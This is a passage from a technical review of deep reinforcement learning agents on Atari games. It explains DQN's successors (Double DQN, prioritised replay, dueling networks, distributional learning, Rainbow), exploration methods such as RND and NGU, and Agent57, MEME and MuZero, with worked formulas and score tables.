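| *Pong* | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| *Breakout* | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| *Q\*bert* | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| *Space Invaders* | 505 | 583 | 723 |
| *Asterix* | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |

The middle run of Blob-PROST beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games. It passed the 75% threshold for "human-level" play in 20 games, compared with 29 for DQN. DQN was far ahead on *Breakout* and *Star Gunner*, while Blob-PROST scored several times as much on *Gravitar* and *Frostbite*. The life signal and the choice of each run's best network probably raised DQN's published scores. Later tests by Machado and colleagues removed both advantages, and neither learner led overall at the end.

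The two approaches still differ in how far they carry over to other tasks. One relies on patches of uniform colour, which are a feature of old video games, whereas a convolutional network makes weaker assumptions that hold for most images.

Networks could also learn from pixels without Q-learning or any other value estimates, as Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their method adds random noise to all the weights, plays an episode with each altered copy, and moves the weights towards the alterations that led to higher total scores. After a billion frames per game, five times DQN's experience, it scored higher than A3C's published one-day results on 23 games and lower on 28. In *Pong*, it learned equally fast with a frame skip of 1, 2, 3 or 4, which fits the idea that repeating actions mainly helps methods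 that learn less well when episodes are long. The results still depended on the network's design. On some games, randomly altered copies of DeepMind's networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, until the researchers added a form of normalisation that made them more sensitive to the input.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an even simpler evolution strategy with DQN's preprocessing and nearly the same network. They did not clip rewards or treat a lost life as the end of an episode, which changed how the players behaved. In *Space Invaders*, the best player hit the valuable mothership every time it appeared. In *Q\*bert*, one player repeatedly jumped off the platform to lure an enemy after it. The player lost a life each time, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one. DQN would have had difficulty learning this trick, because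 its training does not credit an action with points scored after a life is lost. Another *Q\*bert* player found a bug that was worth almost a million points. The method was unreliable, though. Its three *Breakout* runs averaged 106, 80 and 13 points, and in *Seaquest* the players typically ran out of oxygen.

### A game that does not wait

In the emulator, an agent has unlimited time to choose a move, and the move takes effect at once. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) removed both advantages in *Physical Atari*. At the company Keen Technologies, they built a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick, and pointed a camera at a small screen showing the game at 60 frames per second. The whole system costs less than $1,000. About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. This delay is comparable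 to human reaction time, and the game advances about ten frames during it.

The score is still clean. The small screen also displays square codes beside the game picture, which change as rewards arrive and tell the agent whether the latest one was −1, 0 or 1. Other codes mark the corners of the picture so that the software can crop it. The agent also kept much of the DQN recipe: a convolutional network, a replay memory, a target network, ε-greedy exploration and 15 decisions per second. The main changes were these:

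| Part | DQN (2015) | *Physical Atari* |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Four stacked grey frames | Running average of colour frames |
| Recent actions | Not part of the input | Part of the input |
| Real rewards in each target | 1 | 12 |
| Copies to the target network | Every 11 minutes of play | About every second |
| Minibatch | 32 random transitions | 12 random and the 4 newest |
| Optimiser | RMSProp | AdamW, with a simpler method for the last layer |

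In a running average of frames, a moving object leaves a fading trail, which can show its direction much as a stack of frames does. Recent actions are useful because, with the delay, the effects of the last two or three are not yet visible when the agent chooses its next move.

The agent learned *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Assault*, *Asterix* and *Kangaroo* for five and a half hours each, with the same settings for every game. Javed and colleagues repeated each experiment four or five times, for about 145 hours in all, got consistent results and never had to intervene. They report average reward per step instead of game scores, so the results show steady learning but not how close the agent came to DQN, which had 38 days of game time.

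Javed and colleagues also moved the trained agents to a second robot of the same design. After six hours of learning on the first robot, the agents did worse on the second in all six games, especially those where timing matters. In *Pong*, the paddle moved the right way but consistently just missed the ball. When the agents continued learning on the second robot in two of the games, they improved in both.

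## Which changes to the algorithm improved it, and why?

Between 2015 and 2017 researchers, most of them at DeepMind, published a series of changes to how DQN learns and tested nearly all of them on the same Atari games. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2018) combined six of these changes in one agent, then removed them one at a time. Each change addresses a different fault, and some improved performance far more than others.

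Researchers usually reported the median human-normalised score across 57 games after 200 million emulator frames, using the best network from each run. They started test games either after up to 30 idle actions (idle starts) or from positions that a human expert had reached (human starts). DQN's median is 79% with idle starts and 68% with human starts. It is 48% with human starts on the original 49 games, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same test.

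### Double Q-learning: values that are too high

Q-learning's target contains the maximum of several estimates, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The maximum is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 in the other, so it averages +0.5. Now suppose the agent chooses the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from a second set with independent errors. Whichever action it chooses, that value is as likely to be +1 as −1, so it averages 0, the true value.

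The bias grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum over m actions is too high by (m − 1) / (m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for eighteen. Bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. The excess varies between states and actions, so it can change which action looks best.

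DQN already has two sets of weights, so van Hasselt and colleagues used the current network to choose the next action and the target network to value it:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′; θ)

Suppose the reward is 1, the target network's outputs for the next state are 10, 9.6, 9.1 and 9.0, and the current network's are 9.7, 9.9, 9.0 and 9.2. DQN uses the target network's highest value, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Double DQN picks the second action, because the current network ranks it highest, and uses the target network's value for it, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 9.6 = 10.5. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two are not independent and the correction is only partial. Just after each copy, the networks are identical and double DQN gives the same target as DQN.

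To see whether overestimation mattered in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the networks' estimates with the discounted returns that the trained agents earned. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, scores fell as the estimates grew enormously. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true returns. With DQN's settings unchanged, Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% in five-minute episodes with idle starts.

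Tuning improved double DQN further. With human starts, the median score rose from 47.5% for DQN to 88.4% for double DQN and 116.7% for tuned double DQN. The tuned version copied weights to the target network a third as often, took fewer random actions, and used one shared bias for all the outputs. These changes, rather than the new target, accounted for about 40% of its gain over DQN. Many later papers used this tuned agent as their baseline.

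### Prioritised replay: which transitions to train on

DQN samples its replay memory uniformly, although it has little left to learn from many of the stored transitions. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrated the problem with a chain of n states in which any wrong action ends the episode and only the last state gives a reward. With two actions per state, random play reaches the reward once in 2ⁿ attempts, so most of the memory comes from failed attempts. An agent that always replayed the most useful transition needed exponentially fewer updates than one that sampled uniformly.

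No real agent knows which transition is most useful, so Schaul and colleagues used the size of the last error, |δ|, the gap between the target and the estimate when the agent last trained on that transition. They sample transition i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / (sum of pₖ^α over all stored transitions), where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + a small constant

With α = 0, the agent samples transitions uniformly. With α = 0.6, the chosen value, it samples a transition with an error of 1 about four times as often as one with an error of 0.1. New transitions enter the memory with the highest priority, so the agent trains on them soon after they happen. Always replaying the transition with the largest error would work badly, because the agent would keep returning to a few noisy transitions and might never revisit one whose error was small at first.

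Uneven sampling also changes the average that the network learns. If a risky action usually leads to the same result but occasionally to a surprising one, the agent will train on the surprise too often. To correct this, the algorithm multiplies each error by a weight,

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions, and then divides all the weights by the largest one. With β = 1, the transition that comes up four times as often counts a quarter as much each time, which cancels the extra sampling. The agent still benefits, because it makes several small corrections for a large error instead of a single large one. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 and raised it to 1 over the course of training, on the grounds that a small bias matters little while the targets are still changing.

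A version of prioritised replay improved DQN's score on 41 of 49 games. Across 57 games with human starts, prioritised replay raised the median score of tuned double DQN from 111% to 128%, and the agent matched double DQN's typical best score with 38% of the training. A variant that samples transitions by the rank of their error reached only 113%, although Schaul and colleagues had expected it to be more robust.

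Errors can stay large even when there is nothing left to learn. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best estimate is 0.5, and the error stays at 0.5 however long the agent trains. Atari games contain little randomness of this kind, so they are a favorable test of the method.

### Dueling networks: the value of a state and the advantage of an action

In many situations the choice of action hardly matters. In *Enduro*, steering left or right makes a difference only when another car is close, but the agent always needs to estimate how good its position is, because that estimate goes into the target for the previous step. An ordinary DQN update directly trains the output for only one action and affects the other outputs only through the shared layers.

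Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the network after the convolutional layers into two streams. One produces a single number, V(s), for the state. The other produces an advantage, A(s, a), for each action. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions

Without the last term, the split between state value and advantages would be arbitrary. Q-values of 9.2, 9.5, 8.9 and 9.0 could come from a state value of 9 and advantages of 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and 0, or from a state value of 100 and advantages near −91. Subtracting the average advantage fixes the state value at 9.15 and the advantages at 0.05, 0.35, −0.25 and −0.15. Subtracting the largest advantage would match the definition of V better, because V would then equal the value of the best action. Wang and colleagues preferred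 the average because it changes more smoothly during training. It also leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

The dueling network estimates the value of a state, V, separately from the advantage of each action, so every update trains V, whichever action the agent took. This separation also makes it easier to represent small differences between actions. In *Seaquest*, a trained double DQN gave an average state value of about 15, but the best action's value exceeded the next best by only about 0.04.

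The dueling network had a median of 151.5% with idle starts, against 117.8% for tuned double DQN. But Wang and colleagues had also limited the size of the gradients. An ordinary network of about the same size, trained with the same limit, had a median of 132.6%, so a good part of the gain did not come from the two streams. With human starts, the dueling network's median was 117.1%, against 114.1% for the matched network. The dueling network still beat the matched network on 43 of 57 games with idle starts, and on 26 of the 30 games with all 18 actions. That fits the idea that sharing a state value should help most when there are many actions to learn about.

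### Multi-step returns: several rewards before the estimate

A one-step target contains one real reward, and everything after it is an estimate. A three-step target contains three:

target = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a′; θ⁻)

Here s₃ is the state three steps later. Suppose the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the best value in s₃ is 10. The three-step target is 0.98 + 9.70 = 10.68. If the network's value for the next state, s₁, does not yet include the point, that value is 9.80 and the one-step target is 0.99 × 9.80 = 9.70. The estimate for the starting state will then not reflect the point until the values of the two states in between have risen. With three-step targets, a reward can influence a decision 100 steps earlier after 34 copies to the target network instead of 100.

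The disadvantage is that r₂ and r₃ depend on actions the agent took, which may have been poor. Suppose the agent made a good first move, then took a random action and lost a life without scoring. The three-step target for the first move is 0. The one-step target is still 9.70, because it uses the estimated value of the best action in s₁. Training on the three-step target lowers the estimate for a good move because of a later mistake. If 10% of actions are random, at least one of the two later actions is random 19% of the time. For the nine later actions in a ten-step target, the figure is 61%. Even without random actions, the stored rewards come from older versions of the policy.

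Hessel and colleagues tried one-, three- and five-step returns in Rainbow without correcting for this bias. Three and five steps both did well early in training, and three did best by the end. Hessel and colleagues did not report a score for DQN with multi-step returns as its only change.

### Distributional learning: all the possible returns

A Q-value is an average return, so an action that leads to a return of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has the same Q-value, 5, as an action that always gives 5. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. They called the agent C51 because it represents returns with 51 values from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart. For each action, the network outputs a probability for each of these values.

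To build a target, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the best next action, multiplies every return by γ and adds the reward. The results rarely fall on the 51 allowed values, so the algorithm divides each probability between the two nearest. For example, with a reward of 1, a return of 2.0 becomes 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. This lies between 2.8 and 3.2, so 55% of its probability goes to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2. The network then trains to match this distribution using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifying images, with the 51 returns as the categories.

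C51 still chooses the action with the highest average return, so its predictions of risk do not directly affect its play. Its median with idle starts was 178%, and after a quarter of the usual training it beat fully trained DQN on 45 of 57 games. Bellemare and colleagues later corrected its mean from 1,010% to 701% because some test episodes of *Atlantis* had run past the usual 30-minute limit. That game accounted for the whole difference.

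C51 needs a fixed range of returns, chosen in advance. QR-DQN, introduced by Dabney, Rowland and colleagues in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, instead gives each of 200 returns the same probability, 1/200, and learns the returns themselves. To find the value that 90% of returns fall below, it uses a lopsided loss, in which a target one point above the estimate adds 0.9 and a target one point below adds 0.1. The estimate settles where 90% of targets are below it. QR-DQN's median score was 211%, without a dueling network, prioritised replay or double Q-learning.

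### Why does predicting a distribution help?

An agent that chooses actions only by their average return has no obvious use for the rest of the distribution, and theory does not predict the gain from learning it. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates bring the predicted distribution steadily closer to the true one. This guarantee fails once the agent also improves its policy. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both average 0, so the agent may keep switching between them, and the predicted distribution for the state then switches too, even though its average has settled.

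Bellemare and colleagues instead proposed several practical reasons. One is that separate outcomes are easier to learn than their average. In *Space Invaders*, firing too early could lose the agent the game, and the network assigned those actions a substantial probability of a return of 0 alongside the higher returns from surviving. DeepMind (2017) argued in its announcement that an average of such outcomes describes something that never happens. Another proposed reason is that learning 51 probabilities per action gives the shared layers more to learn from than a single number.

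The loss function may also matter. Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, trained ordinary value estimates with a cross-entropy loss instead of the usual squared error and found significant improvements in several domains, including with larger networks. They attributed most of the benefit to better handling of noisy targets and of targets that change during training. With squared error, the correction to the network's output grows in proportion to the error, so one extreme target can disturb many estimates. With cross-entropy, the correction to each output is a difference between two probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1.

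DQN's error clipping also limits large corrections, but it distorts the average. In the earlier example, the estimate settled near 10.1 instead of 11. A network that predicts a distribution over a range that includes both targets learns a probability of 0.9 for 10 and 0.1 for 20, which gives an average of 11.

The classification loss cannot be the whole explanation, because QR-DQN scored higher than C51 without using one. Both agents predict many numbers per action, and in both, no single target can move those predictions very far. The published scores do not show how much each of these properties contributes.

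### Noisy layers: exploration without random actions

An ε-greedy agent moves at random equally often in every state, including those where it has already learned a good action. Isolated random moves rarely add up to the long series of correct moves that a game like *Montezuma's Revenge* requires.

Noisy layers put the randomness into the network's weights instead. An ordinary layer with input x computes y = b + Wx. A noisy layer adds a random term:

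y = b + Wx + ( b′ × ε₁ + (W′ × ε₂) x )

The program draws ε₁ and ε₂ at random, and b′ and W′ are learned numbers that set the size of the noise in each weight. If a layer has one weight of 2, with a noise size of 0.5, and its input is 3, the output is 6 plus 1.5 times a random number. If training reduces the noise size to 0.1, the random part shrinks to a fifth of that. Because the noise also depends on the input, the agent can become consistent in familiar situations while still varying its play in others. It always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it needs no schedule for ε.

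In Hessel and colleagues' tests with idle starts, DQN had a median score of 79%, and DQN with noisy layers had 118%. Part of that gap may come from the original DQN's high ε in training.

### Rainbow: six changes in one agent

Rainbow combines these changes. It predicts 51 probabilities per action and builds its targets from three real rewards. The current network chooses the action in the state three steps later, and the target network supplies that action's distribution. The network has separate streams for state value and advantage, and noisy layers replace the fully connected ones. The agent samples transitions according to their cross-entropy-type loss instead of the size of the error in the average return. Hessel and colleagues suggest this may work better when returns are random.

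Testing every combination of settings would have taken too much computation, so the Rainbow researchers started from the published values and adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand. They used the same settings for all 57 games. The table shows median scores for Rainbow and for agents with fewer changes.

| Agent | Idle starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
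| DQN with noisy layers | 118% | 102% |
| Double DQN with prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with dueling network | 151% | 117% |
| C51 | 185% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 231% | 153% |

Rainbow matched DQN's final median after 7 million frames and passed the best final score of any other agent after 44 million. It improved on earlier agents both in games they already played well and in games where they scored far below the human tester. A full run took about ten days on one graphics processor.

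Every agent in the table had a lower median with human starts, which suggests that each had adapted to the positions it usually met in its own play. Rainbow's lead over C51 also shrank, from 46 points to 28. The table omits QR-DQN, whose published median of 211% with idle starts is close to Rainbow's 231%. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate studies, but QR-DQN's one change seems to have achieved most of what Rainbow's six did together.

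### Which removals hurt most

Hessel and colleagues then trained six more agents, each with one part of Rainbow missing.

Removing prioritised replay or multi-step returns from Rainbow hurt its performance the most. The full agent beat each of these two reduced versions on 53 of 57 games. Both removals slowed early learning, and removing multi-step returns also lowered the final score.

Removing distributional learning made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames. After that, the agent without it fell behind, mostly on games where it was already near or above the human tester's level. This suggests that distributional learning did not mainly help the agent get started.

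Without noisy layers, Rainbow's median was lower. The effect varied widely, with large losses on several games and small gains on others.

Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning from Rainbow had little effect on the median score, though both components helped on some games and hurt on others. To find out why double Q-learning had so little effect, Hessel and colleagues compared the agents' predictions with the returns they actually earned. The returns were often above 10, the highest value that Rainbow's distribution can represent, so the predictions were too low, whereas DQN's had been too high. The fixed upper limit had already removed much of the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects. Double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range.

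Removing one part from Rainbow measures what that part adds to the other five, which can differ greatly from its value alone. Double Q-learning improved DQN substantially but was nearly redundant in Rainbow. Multi-step returns may also owe some of their importance to the other parts, because the noisy layers replace ε-greedy exploration and so remove one source of misleading rewards. The ranking applies only to 200 million frames of training, since the dueling network, which Rainbow did not need, had the best median in Korkmaz's much shorter tests.

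### Desktop agents since Rainbow

*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six more improvements to Rainbow to produce BTR. After 200 million frames, BTR reached a human-normalised interquartile mean of 740% on 60 Atari games. This is not directly comparable with Rainbow's 231%, which is a median over a different set of games.

BTR completes 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC, compared with about ten days for Rainbow in 2017. Faster hardware explains some of the difference, but Clark and colleagues also designed the agent to use less computation. A researcher with one computer can therefore run a full-length Atari experiment and more easily repeat it with different seeds. With few changes to the algorithm, they also trained BTR to play three much more complex games, *Super Mario Galaxy*, *Mario Kart* and *Mortal Kombat*.

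## What did it take to beat the human reference on every game?

By 2019 the best agents scored many times as much as the human games tester on a typical Atari game but almost nothing on a few others. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this gap with MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game. MuZero's median human-normalised score over 57 games was 2,382%, yet it scored below the tester on six of them. Its 27,469% on *Beam Rider* alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean score, so a zero on another game barely changes the mean.

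To expose such failures, Badia and colleagues capped each game's score at 100% before averaging. MuZero's capped mean was 89.9%. The 51 games on which it beat the tester count for 100% each, so the other six must average about 4%. The failures have two main causes. In some games the agent almost never finds a reward to learn from, and in others the reward comes so long after the actions that the agent cannot connect the two.

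### The first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*

To reach the first reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a key, the player climbs down two ladders, crosses the screen and a suspended platform, jumps over a monster and climbs another ladder (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016, *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*). This takes about 70 decisions (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*). If only one of the 18 joystick actions were right each time, a random player would succeed once in 18⁷⁰ attempts, or about 7 × 10⁸⁷.

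That figure is far too pessimistic, because many wrong actions only waste time. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The reward is still too rare for DQN. If the agent finds the key three times while it fills its memory of a million transitions, and trains on each transition about eight times, then about 24 of its 8 million samples contain a reward.

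If a random player has one chance in 4,000 of reaching the next reward before dying, it has one in 16 million of reaching two in a row and one in 64 billion of reaching three. The game also doesn't penalize standing still, so the memory can fill with transitions in which nothing happens.

### A result that arrives at the end

In *Skiing*, by contrast, the agent easily reaches the reward but must work out which of its many turns lost it the most time. The player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. According to Badia and colleagues, the reward comes only at the end and depends on the total time.

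Discounting shrinks the effect of a delayed penalty. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, almost nothing remains of a penalty 1,000 agent steps away, or about 67 seconds. With 0.997, the penalty keeps 5% of its size, and with 0.9999 it keeps 90%. A factor as high as 0.9999 makes returns vary much more between episodes, so the agent needs more data.

### Rewarding the agent for novelty

One remedy for rare rewards is to add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With a table, the agent can count its visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count grows. Atari screens seldom repeat exactly, so almost every count would be zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a model that estimates the probability of each screen. If the model gives a screen probability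 ρ before training on it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

N = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more example of a screen doubles the probability the model assigns to it, from 0.001 to 0.002, the screen's pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.00101, the pseudo-count is about 100, because the extra example barely changed the model's estimate. The bonus is 0.05 / √(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. It is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

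With this bonus, a double DQN agent learned to move consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus also helped A3C, the actor-critic method with parallel players. It reduced the number of games on which A3C failed to score 50% more than a random player from 15 to 10, out of 60.

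Random network distillation (RND) avoids the probability model. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random weights never change, on the screens the agent sees. The trained network makes large errors on unfamiliar screens, so its error serves as the bonus. Burda and colleagues chose this task because an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen could collect the bonus forever by watching something unpredictable, such as static on a television.

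An agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen walked back and forth between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict exactly when it would cross. It averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for random network distillation (RND). The table compares RND with PPO, the same actor-critic method, without a bonus. Each agent trained for about 2 billion frames, ten times DQN's 200 million.

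| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

PPO scored 2,497 points without any bonus, which suggests that a large amount of play alone can get an agent past the first key. RND's gain also came from exploration, since an agent that received only the bonus, without the game's reward, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms.

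The bonus did not help with plans whose reward comes late. The first level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player must therefore save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, and give up the points for opening them. RND agents did this only rarely and by accident. Once they had collected the rewards they knew how to reach, they often kept jumping over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments stayed rare in their experience.

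### Starting from the middle of the game

Hosu and Rebedea shortened the path to the reward instead. They saved 100 positions from a person's play of each game and started every training episode from one of them, chosen at random. Some of these positions are close enough to a reward for ε-greedy exploration to find it. Hosu and Rebedea also started the test games from the saved positions, so their scores are not comparable with those of agents that start at the beginning.

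Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, started each episode from a state in one recorded game and reached 74,500 points. In a toy problem, they showed that the time standard methods take to learn grows exponentially with the number of states between rewards, while the time their method takes grows only quadratically. With two actions and 30 states, the exponential term, 2³⁰, is about a billion, and the quadratic term, 30², is 900.

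Go-Explore needs no human player. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores from there, so it does not have to repeat the difficult route. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) say it performs as generally as Agent57, the first agent to beat the tester on all 57 games. They add that it recognises places by shrinking the screen in a way that is highly specific to Atari.

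The main objection to these methods is that they restore saved game states. An emulator allows this, but a physical robot cannot reload an earlier state. Burda and colleagues also note that learning from demonstrations benefits from a deterministic game, and that the demonstration methods they reviewed did not use sticky actions. Some of those results may depend on repeating a fixed series of moves.

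### Many players and a memory

Ape-X and R2D2, both from 2018, started each game from its usual beginning and collected far more experience. Ape-X divides DQN's loop between many actors and one learner. Each actor plays its own copy of the game and sends transitions to a shared prioritised replay memory. The learner trains on samples from that memory and regularly sends the actors its new weights.

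The actors also explore to different degrees. Agent57 later used the same scheme with 256 actors, whose probability of taking a random action, ε, ranged from 0.4 down to about 0.00026, or once in 3,800 decisions. Some actors therefore try unlikely moves, while others follow the current policy almost exactly and reach late parts of the game.

R2D2 added a recurrent layer as a memory and was trained on sequences of 80 steps. Memory could matter in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the screen shows how many keys the player holds but not which doors are already open in other rooms. R2D2 outscored the human tester on 52 of 57 games, with a median score of 1,936%. But more data and memory were not enough for the hardest games. In tests by Badia and colleagues, a version of R2D2 trained on longer sequences averaged 567 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0 on *Pitfall!*.

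### Never Give Up

Never Give Up, or NGU, combined R2D2 with a novelty bonus. RND's bonus fades as rooms become familiar, which removes the incentive to cross them again on the way to new ones. NGU multiplies two measures:

bonus = novelty within this episode × min( max(α, 1), 5 )

NGU measures novelty within the episode by comparing the current screen with a memory of earlier screens from that episode. It multiplies the result by α, an RND error that measures novelty over the whole of training. If the novelty within the episode is 0.4 and α is 3, the bonus is 1.2. After many visits in earlier games, α falls below 1, but NGU then uses 1 in its place, so the bonus settles at 0.4. The agent therefore still gets a bonus when it first enters a familiar room in each new game, but the bonus soon disappears if it stays there.

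NGU learned 32 policies with one network. Each policy maximised the game's reward plus β times the bonus, with a different β for each policy and a β of zero for the one that maximised only the game's reward. The policies with a small β also had higher discount factors, because the game's rewards are far apart while the bonus arrives constantly. At the start of each episode, an actor picked one of the 32 policies at random.

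NGU did much better on the hard games but worse on some ordinary ones, and it beat the human tester on only 51 games. In *Surround*, where R2D2 got the best possible score, NGU played no better than random. NGU gave each of its policies the same amount of play, whether or not the policy suited the game.

### Agent57

Badia and colleagues made three changes to NGU. They used separate networks to estimate the game's reward and the bonus, trained on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80, and let the agent choose among the 32 policies.

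A toy problem illustrates the need for separate networks. In a room of 15 × 15 squares, touching a coin gives one point and ends the episode. To maximize points, a policy should go straight to the coin, but to maximize novelty, it should visit every other square first. When a single network represented both sets of values, the policy trained for points stopped finding the coin as the novelty bonus grew. With separate networks, it learned reliably. *Surround* is similar because trapping the opponent restarts the round and ends exploration. With separate networks, NGU's score there rose from the level of random play to nearly the maximum.

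Each actor chooses among policies with a multi-armed bandit algorithm. It tracks the game score each policy earned in recent episodes, adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried, and picks the one with the highest total. Half the time it instead picks at random, so that it can detect when another policy has become better. The policies' discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999. In *Skiing* the agent soon settled on a high discount factor, while in *Gravitar* it began with exploratory policies and moved to higher discount factors later.

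No single discount factor could have beaten the human reference on every game. With a discount factor of 0.9999 instead of the usual one, an R2D2 variant improved its *Skiing* score from −10,784 to −4,596, just short of the human tester's −4,337, but its *Solaris* score fell from 52,501 to 14,815.

| Agent | Games above tester | Capped mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 52 | 94.3% | 1,936% | 50% |
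| NGU | 51 | 95.1% | 1,360% | 64% |
| MuZero | 51 | 89.9% | 2,382% | 0.03% |
| R2D2 with the bandit | 54 | 96.9% | 2,358% | 93% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 100% | 1,933% | 117% |

Agent57 passed the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames. It took longer on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, and longest on *Skiing*, which needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play of that one game. R2D2 with a choice of discount factors and no novelty bonus passed the tester on 54 games and had a higher median score than Agent57, so the bonus mattered mainly for the last few games.

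Agent57 only narrowly beat the human tester on *Skiing*. It scored −4,203, or 101% of the way from random play to the tester's score, with a standard deviation of 608 across six runs. Badia and colleagues reported the highest average score reached during training and did not use sticky actions. These choices could have decided the result on *Skiing*, but they could hardly explain the result on *Pitfall!*, where Agent57 scored 18,756 against the tester's 6,464.

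### The same result with far less play

Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind cut the number of frames needed from 78 billion to 390 million with an agent called MEME. The reduction varied by game, from 9-fold on *Road Runner* to 721-fold on *Skiing*, with a median of 35-fold.

The most important change dealt with the delay that a target network causes. MEME takes its targets from the current network and uses the older copy only as a safeguard. It skips an update if the current estimate is already far from the older network's and the update would push it further away. Suppose the older network's value is 10, the allowed distance is 2 and the current estimate is 12.5. MEME skips an update toward 13 but makes one toward 11, which brings the estimate closer to 10. Performance fell more when Kapturowski and colleagues replaced this method with ordinary targets than when they removed any other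 component.

MEME also trains all 32 policies on every sequence, whereas Agent57 trains only the policy that produced it. So when an exploratory policy makes a lucky discovery, the others learn from it at once.

After 200 million frames, the number DQN trained on in 2015, MEME had already outscored the human tester on 54 games. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned its settings on eight games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!*, *Skiing* and *Solaris*, so its success on those four is weaker evidence of generality than its success on *Private Eye*. MEME gave similar results with sticky actions.

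### MuZero: planning with a learned model

MuZero also plays chess, Go and shogi. Unlike DQN, it learns to predict the rewards a series of actions would bring, the value of the resulting position and the moves likely to be good there. Before each move, it uses these predictions to search through possible continuations.

| Game | Human tester | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 16,927 | 4,549,994 | 300,510 |
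| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 6,952 | 243,401 | 63,994 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 0 | 9,352 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 15,300 | 79,716 |
| *Skiing* | −4,337 | −29,968 | −4,203 |
| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 57 | 44,200 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 0.4 | 2,624 |

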